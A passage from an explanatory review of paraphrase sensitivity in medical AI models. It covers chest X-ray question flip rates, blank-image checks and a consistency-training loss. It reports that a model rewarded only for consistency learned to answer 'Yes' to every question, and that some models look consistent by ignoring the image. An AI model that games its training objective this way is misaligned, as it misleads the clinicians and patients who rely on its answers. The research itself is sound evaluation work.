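Gemma 4 made more factual errors with the trained rule than with the fixed questions on all three datasets, so the saving came with lower accuracy for that model. On one dataset, its error rate was 0.14 with the trained rule and 0.01 with the fixed questions. Llama made fewer errors with the trained rule (a rate of 0.06, against 0.11 with the fixed questions).

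These results are only loosely related to triage. One language model simulated the users, and another scored the replies on how well they suited the user's knowledge and beliefs. This scoring favors a chatbot that has asked about those things. The experiment did not test whether questions bring out a missing symptom or make advice more consistent across different descriptions of the same illness. Questions also take time, so in a possible emergency a chatbot should give urgent advice before asking them.

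### Training a model to be consistent

The clearest results on training come from models that answer questions about medical images. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used GPT-4 to paraphrase 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-5-mini then applied an unusually strict rule, keeping a paraphrase only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. This left 92,856 paraphrases.

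Flip rates across nine models ranged from about 3% to 37%. Swapping a term for a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", flipped 6% to 8% of answers. Small changes in how the question asked about a finding, from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", flipped 25% to 35%. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper defines a flip rate per question in one place and per paraphrase in another. If one of a question's four paraphrases changes the answer, the flip rate for that question is 100% under the first definition and 25% under the second.

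A model can also be consistent because it ignores the image. To check for this, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each X-ray with a blank image and, separately, with another patient's X-ray.

| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

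The larger MedGemma was the most consistent of the three and seemed to depend least on the image. Some agreement between its answers with the real image and with a blank one is expected, since a blank image and a healthy chest both suggest "no", but 85% is high enough to make its consistency suspect.

Sadanandan and Behzadan see a trade-off between consistency and attention to the image, but three models are too few to establish one. CheXagent also doesn't fit the pattern, because it flipped more often than the smaller MedGemma while depending less on the image. The table covers only questions about whether a finding is present, and on the full set of American questions, the smaller MedGemma was the steadier of the two. The blank-image test is still a useful check, like the edited cases in *MedEinst* for text chatbots.

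In a follow-up, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained the smaller MedGemma to change its answer less often when a question is reworded. In one example, using the same X-ray, the model's score for "yes" was 8.75 higher than for "no" when the question was "Is there pleural effusion?", but 0.625 lower when it was "Is pleural fluid present?". By the sampling formula, the probability of "yes" fell from over 99.9% to 35%. Answers to borderline questions flip most easily, but a model that looks certain under one wording may not be certain under another.

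Their first attempt rewarded only consistency, and the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question. They then added a penalty for wrong answers. If *p* and *p*′ are the model's probabilities for the original and the paraphrase, and *y* is the correct answer, training minimised

½[KL(*p* ‖ *p*′) + KL(*p*′ ‖ *p*)] − ln *p*(*y*) − ln *p*′(*y*)

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they match. A model that always answers "yes" makes the first part zero, but the second part becomes very large whenever the correct answer is "no".

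After training on 500 pairs of questions, the model flipped on 7 of 158 test questions, down from 23. It answered 130 (82%) correctly, down from 133, a difference well within chance. The correct answers were split evenly between "yes" and "no", so a model that ignored the X-rays would have been unlikely to score 82% unless the questions gave the answers away. On Spanish X-rays that it had not trained on, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

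The number of layers adjusted in training seems to affect both sensitivity and accuracy. In *PSF-Med*, a version with adjustments in every layer had the lowest flip rate on the American X-rays, at 3.3%, but was right on only 40.0% of the Spanish questions. A version with adjustments in five layers flipped slightly more often, at 4.2%, but was right on 82.1%, so a developer choosing by flip rate alone would have picked the less accurate model.

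The same approach would be harder to use for health advice because it needs questions with one correct answer and paraphrases that mean the same thing. If the training pairs included two headache messages that differed only in the word "suddenly", the model would learn to ignore a warning sign.

### Guidance or repair

Researchers who regard the sensitivity as a defect can be encouraged by the X-ray results, in which training removed about two thirds of the flips with little downside. They can also object that guidance leaves the work to patients, who have no control over the part of the prompt that the developer writes.

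The case for guidance is partly practical, because a hospital that pays for access to GPT-5-mini usually can't retrain it but can avoid adding a rewriting step that makes the model miss dangerous conditions more often. A more fundamental reason is that training for consistency requires somebody to decide what the consistent answer should be, and even two clinicians often disagreed on an open list of diagnoses. Training the model to give the same list every time would hide the choice between a long list and a short one without showing which the patient needed.

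Repair therefore seems better where the correct answer is settled, as with a finding on an X-ray or a clear emergency. A patient with meningitis shouldn't need to know how to phrase a question. Guidance is more useful where a good answer depends on what the person wants to know, although a chatbot could provide much of it by offering to list the dangerous possibilities.
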